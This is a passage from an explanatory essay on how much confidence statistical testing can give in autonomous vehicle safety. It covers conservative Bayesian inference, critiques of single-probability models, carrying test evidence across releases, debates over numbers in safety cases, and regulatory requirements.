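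Recording the type is better, though it can be difficult. If the monitor makes the car brake and there is no accident, that doesn't show whether braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, including how other road users would have reacted. That reconstruction may be wrong, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not include this uncertainty.

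Simple counts also leave out driving conditions. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to models that use a single accident probability for every mile. He divides the operational design domain into five sets of conditions. Each has its own accident probability, and the share of driving in each is also uncertain. In his invented example, five cars drive 500 miles without an accident. The single-probability model then predicts fewer accidents than before, while the detailed model predicts more accidents than before.

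The detailed model treats the test miles as evidence about where the cars will drive. The assessor originally expected 10% of miles to be in the most dangerous conditions, but 127 of the 500 test miles were, so the expected share rises to about 23%. His figures imply that the predicted average rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles, even though the car now looks safer in each of the five conditions.

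The example is a fair warning about single-probability models, but it depends on how the company chose its test routes. If it deliberately sent cars into difficult conditions, those miles are not evidence about where customers will drive. With the original mix of conditions, the same clean miles would have lowered the prediction to 1.95. The example also gives the original mix only as much weight as 100 miles of driving, so the 500 test miles easily outweigh it.

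Popov includes conservative Bayesian inference among the methods that can be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad reply that the method would have been conservative if the analyst had included the driving conditions in the calculation. Both sides therefore accept that its guarantee of conservatism covers only what is in the model. For the pedestrian question, an analyst should at least separate day from night and dry weather from rain before combining the counts.

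Both methods also assume that successive demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when the assessor doubts this. As the clean run gets longer, the worst-case confidence first rises and then falls, eventually towards zero. A very long clean run may mean that the monitor is good, but it may also mean that the monitor has so far met only easy conditions. The stronger the doubt about independence, the sooner the confidence starts to fall. A company that tests only through a dry summer would eventually gain no further confidence from testing in the same conditions.

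### Carrying evidence to a new release

Most companies will have changed the software before they finish a long test. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old evidence counts if the assessor has some confidence that the new release is no worse. Suppose the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old release met its strict target, and that release then completed the 7,500 clean demands. The table gives how many more demands are needed to support the same claim of 10⁻⁴ for the new release.

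| Confidence that the new release is no worse | Further failure-free demands |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 2,000 |
| 95% | 7,800 |
| 90% | 12,500 |
| 80% | 19,000 |

At 95%, the old evidence already saves no work, because an assessor with 90% confidence in the new release itself could start again and need only 7,500. Zhao and colleagues found the same apparent paradox. They explain that starting again requires direct confidence that the new release meets the strict target, whereas here the assessor has only a comparison with the old one. The assessor should compare both calculations and judge which belief the evidence supports better.

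The invented record of 40 earlier releases suggests at most 95% confidence that the next release is no worse, or 75% if only the 8 most similar releases are counted. At 75% confidence, the next release needs about 21,600 test demands.

More evidence about the old release doesn't always reduce the testing that the new release needs. In Zhao and colleagues' example with road deaths, more miles without a death reduce the required testing at first but increase it past a certain point. An extraordinarily long record without a death suggests that the old release was close to perfect, and an assessor who is not certain that the new release is as good must then consider that it may fall short of that.

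Some companies might prefer to rely on the trend in how often test drivers have to take over because the automation has failed. These takeovers usually become rarer as the software improves. Zhao and colleagues regard the trend as useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. An update can make the car worse even when the overall trend is downward, and a forecast based on the trend would not change until the next failure. Drivers may also take over less often because they have come to trust the car too much.

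Salako and Muhammad mention an approach that spreads the risk over time. The company releases a few cars at first, uses their safe operation to calculate a cautious prediction for the next period, and enlarges the fleet only as far as that prediction justifies. This limits the harm if the experts were wrong about the new release, though members of the public bear some of the risk of testing it.

### Whether safety cases should contain such numbers

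Conservative Bayesian inference calculates confidence in a claim about a probability. Other methods use confidence in each piece of evidence to calculate how confident a reader should be in the whole safety case. Engineers disagree about whether either kind of figure should influence a release decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, think numbers can help people reason explicitly. Their example is the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. Reviewers can also see from a number what the company has assumed. If the safety case gives 90% confidence in the strict target, a reviewer can ask why it is not 80% and see that the difference amounts to about 8,000 test demands.

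With numbers, the company can also find out which disagreements matter. If the software has completed 30,000 demands without a failure, the company can support its claim whether the expert's confidence was 50% or 90%, so it doesn't need to settle the question, but if the software has completed only 8,000, the case depends on the answer. Finally, a company that uses the same threshold for every product can make more consistent decisions, and can deliberately require less confidence for less dangerous functions.

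Critics object that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence in safety cases. Most of the techniques' inventors had offered a worked example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a study of past systems. When Graydon and Holloway altered the examples, nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible results. They concluded that such techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

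Bloomfield and Rushby have abandoned one of their own methods for a related reason. It multiplied together the confidence in each supporting claim, so the main claim in a large safety case would always receive a low figure, almost regardless of the quality of the argument. With ten independent claims at 95% each, the method gives 60% for the main claim, and a more cautious version that adds up the doubts gives 50%.

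Their new method takes account of each claim's purpose in the argument. Suppose that an inspection and a test each leave a 10% doubt. If they check different parts of the software and both parts have to be sound, the combined confidence is 81%. If they are independent checks for the same fault, it may be as high as 99%. The analyst has to understand the argument before choosing a formula, and the higher figure again depends on judging that the checks are independent.

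Bloomfield and Rushby report that their new method does not fail on Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, which answers part of the criticism. The method could still give poor estimates in other cases, and nobody has yet compared its results with the later safety records of many systems. Conservative Bayesian inference is mathematically sound, but again no study has checked how often the claims it supported with 95% confidence turned out to be true.

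Companies may also adjust the numbers until they get the answer they need. A team that has completed only 5,000 clean demands can reach 95% by raising the expert's confidence from 90% to just over 92%. No panel can distinguish those two figures, and a manager who knows the release date will find reasons to prefer the higher one. The best defence is to fix the expert's confidence before anyone knows the test results or how many demands the company can afford to test, and to have someone outside the project run the elicitation.

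Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and others have suggested that safety cases can do harm, aside from their cost. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it so. It cites the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, for which the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor.

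Calculating probabilities could take time away from looking for triggering conditions that nobody has listed. For example, an engineer might spend a month defending an estimate of 92% instead of 90%. People who set out to show that a system is safe also tend to look for evidence that it is. Hobbs reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this confirmation bias.

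Habli and colleagues reject some of the criticisms because they start from false premises, such as the idea that companies always wait until development is over to write a safety case. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. One response is to make the search for faults part of the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how this works in Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach. After building the positive argument, the team looks for "defeaters", meaning doubts and objections that could undermine it, and tries to resolve each one. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only after these steps, and treat them as a supplement.

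This order seems right for learned perception. The probabilities help show how much the case depends on an expert's belief, but a panel that starts with them may stop looking for new hazards once the figure is high enough. A good elicitation also helps by giving reasons as well as numbers. When the network developer heard about the track test with dark clothing at dusk, the engineers got a higher estimate and a condition to investigate.

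### What standards and regulators ask for

Certifiers usually judge whether a product reduces the risk of specific losses to an acceptable level. However, they differ greatly in how they decide and what evidence they require (Leveson, 2016, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*). Vehicle rules mostly require an argument and let manufacturers choose how to calculate confidence.

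UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is the standard most directly concerned with safety cases. It requires a structured argument with evidence, an independent assessment, and measurements after release that would show if the argument was wrong. Its long lists of hazards and common mistakes are meant to keep teams from overlooking something. It doesn't set an acceptable failure probability or a required number of test miles, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A company could include an elicited probability in a UL 4600 safety case, but the assessor would expect the company to justify the number and check it against experience on the road.

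In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects after release, as it did with Waymo and the school buses. UN Regulation 157, which covers motorway systems such as BMW's, requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. An authority examines the manufacturer's safety concept and tests the vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 compares self-driving cars with careful and competent human drivers but does not quantify the comparison.

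The European Union comes closest to asking for one. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable. If a company allotted 1% of this to the partly blocked lane, the invented figures of the BMW example would again give a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter. If the expert were 90% confident that the system met a much stricter target, the company would need about 1.5 million encounters without a failure to support that limit, or 75 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours. If the expert were 95% confident, the company would need none, so an authority that accepted the calculation would in effect be approving the expert's judgement.
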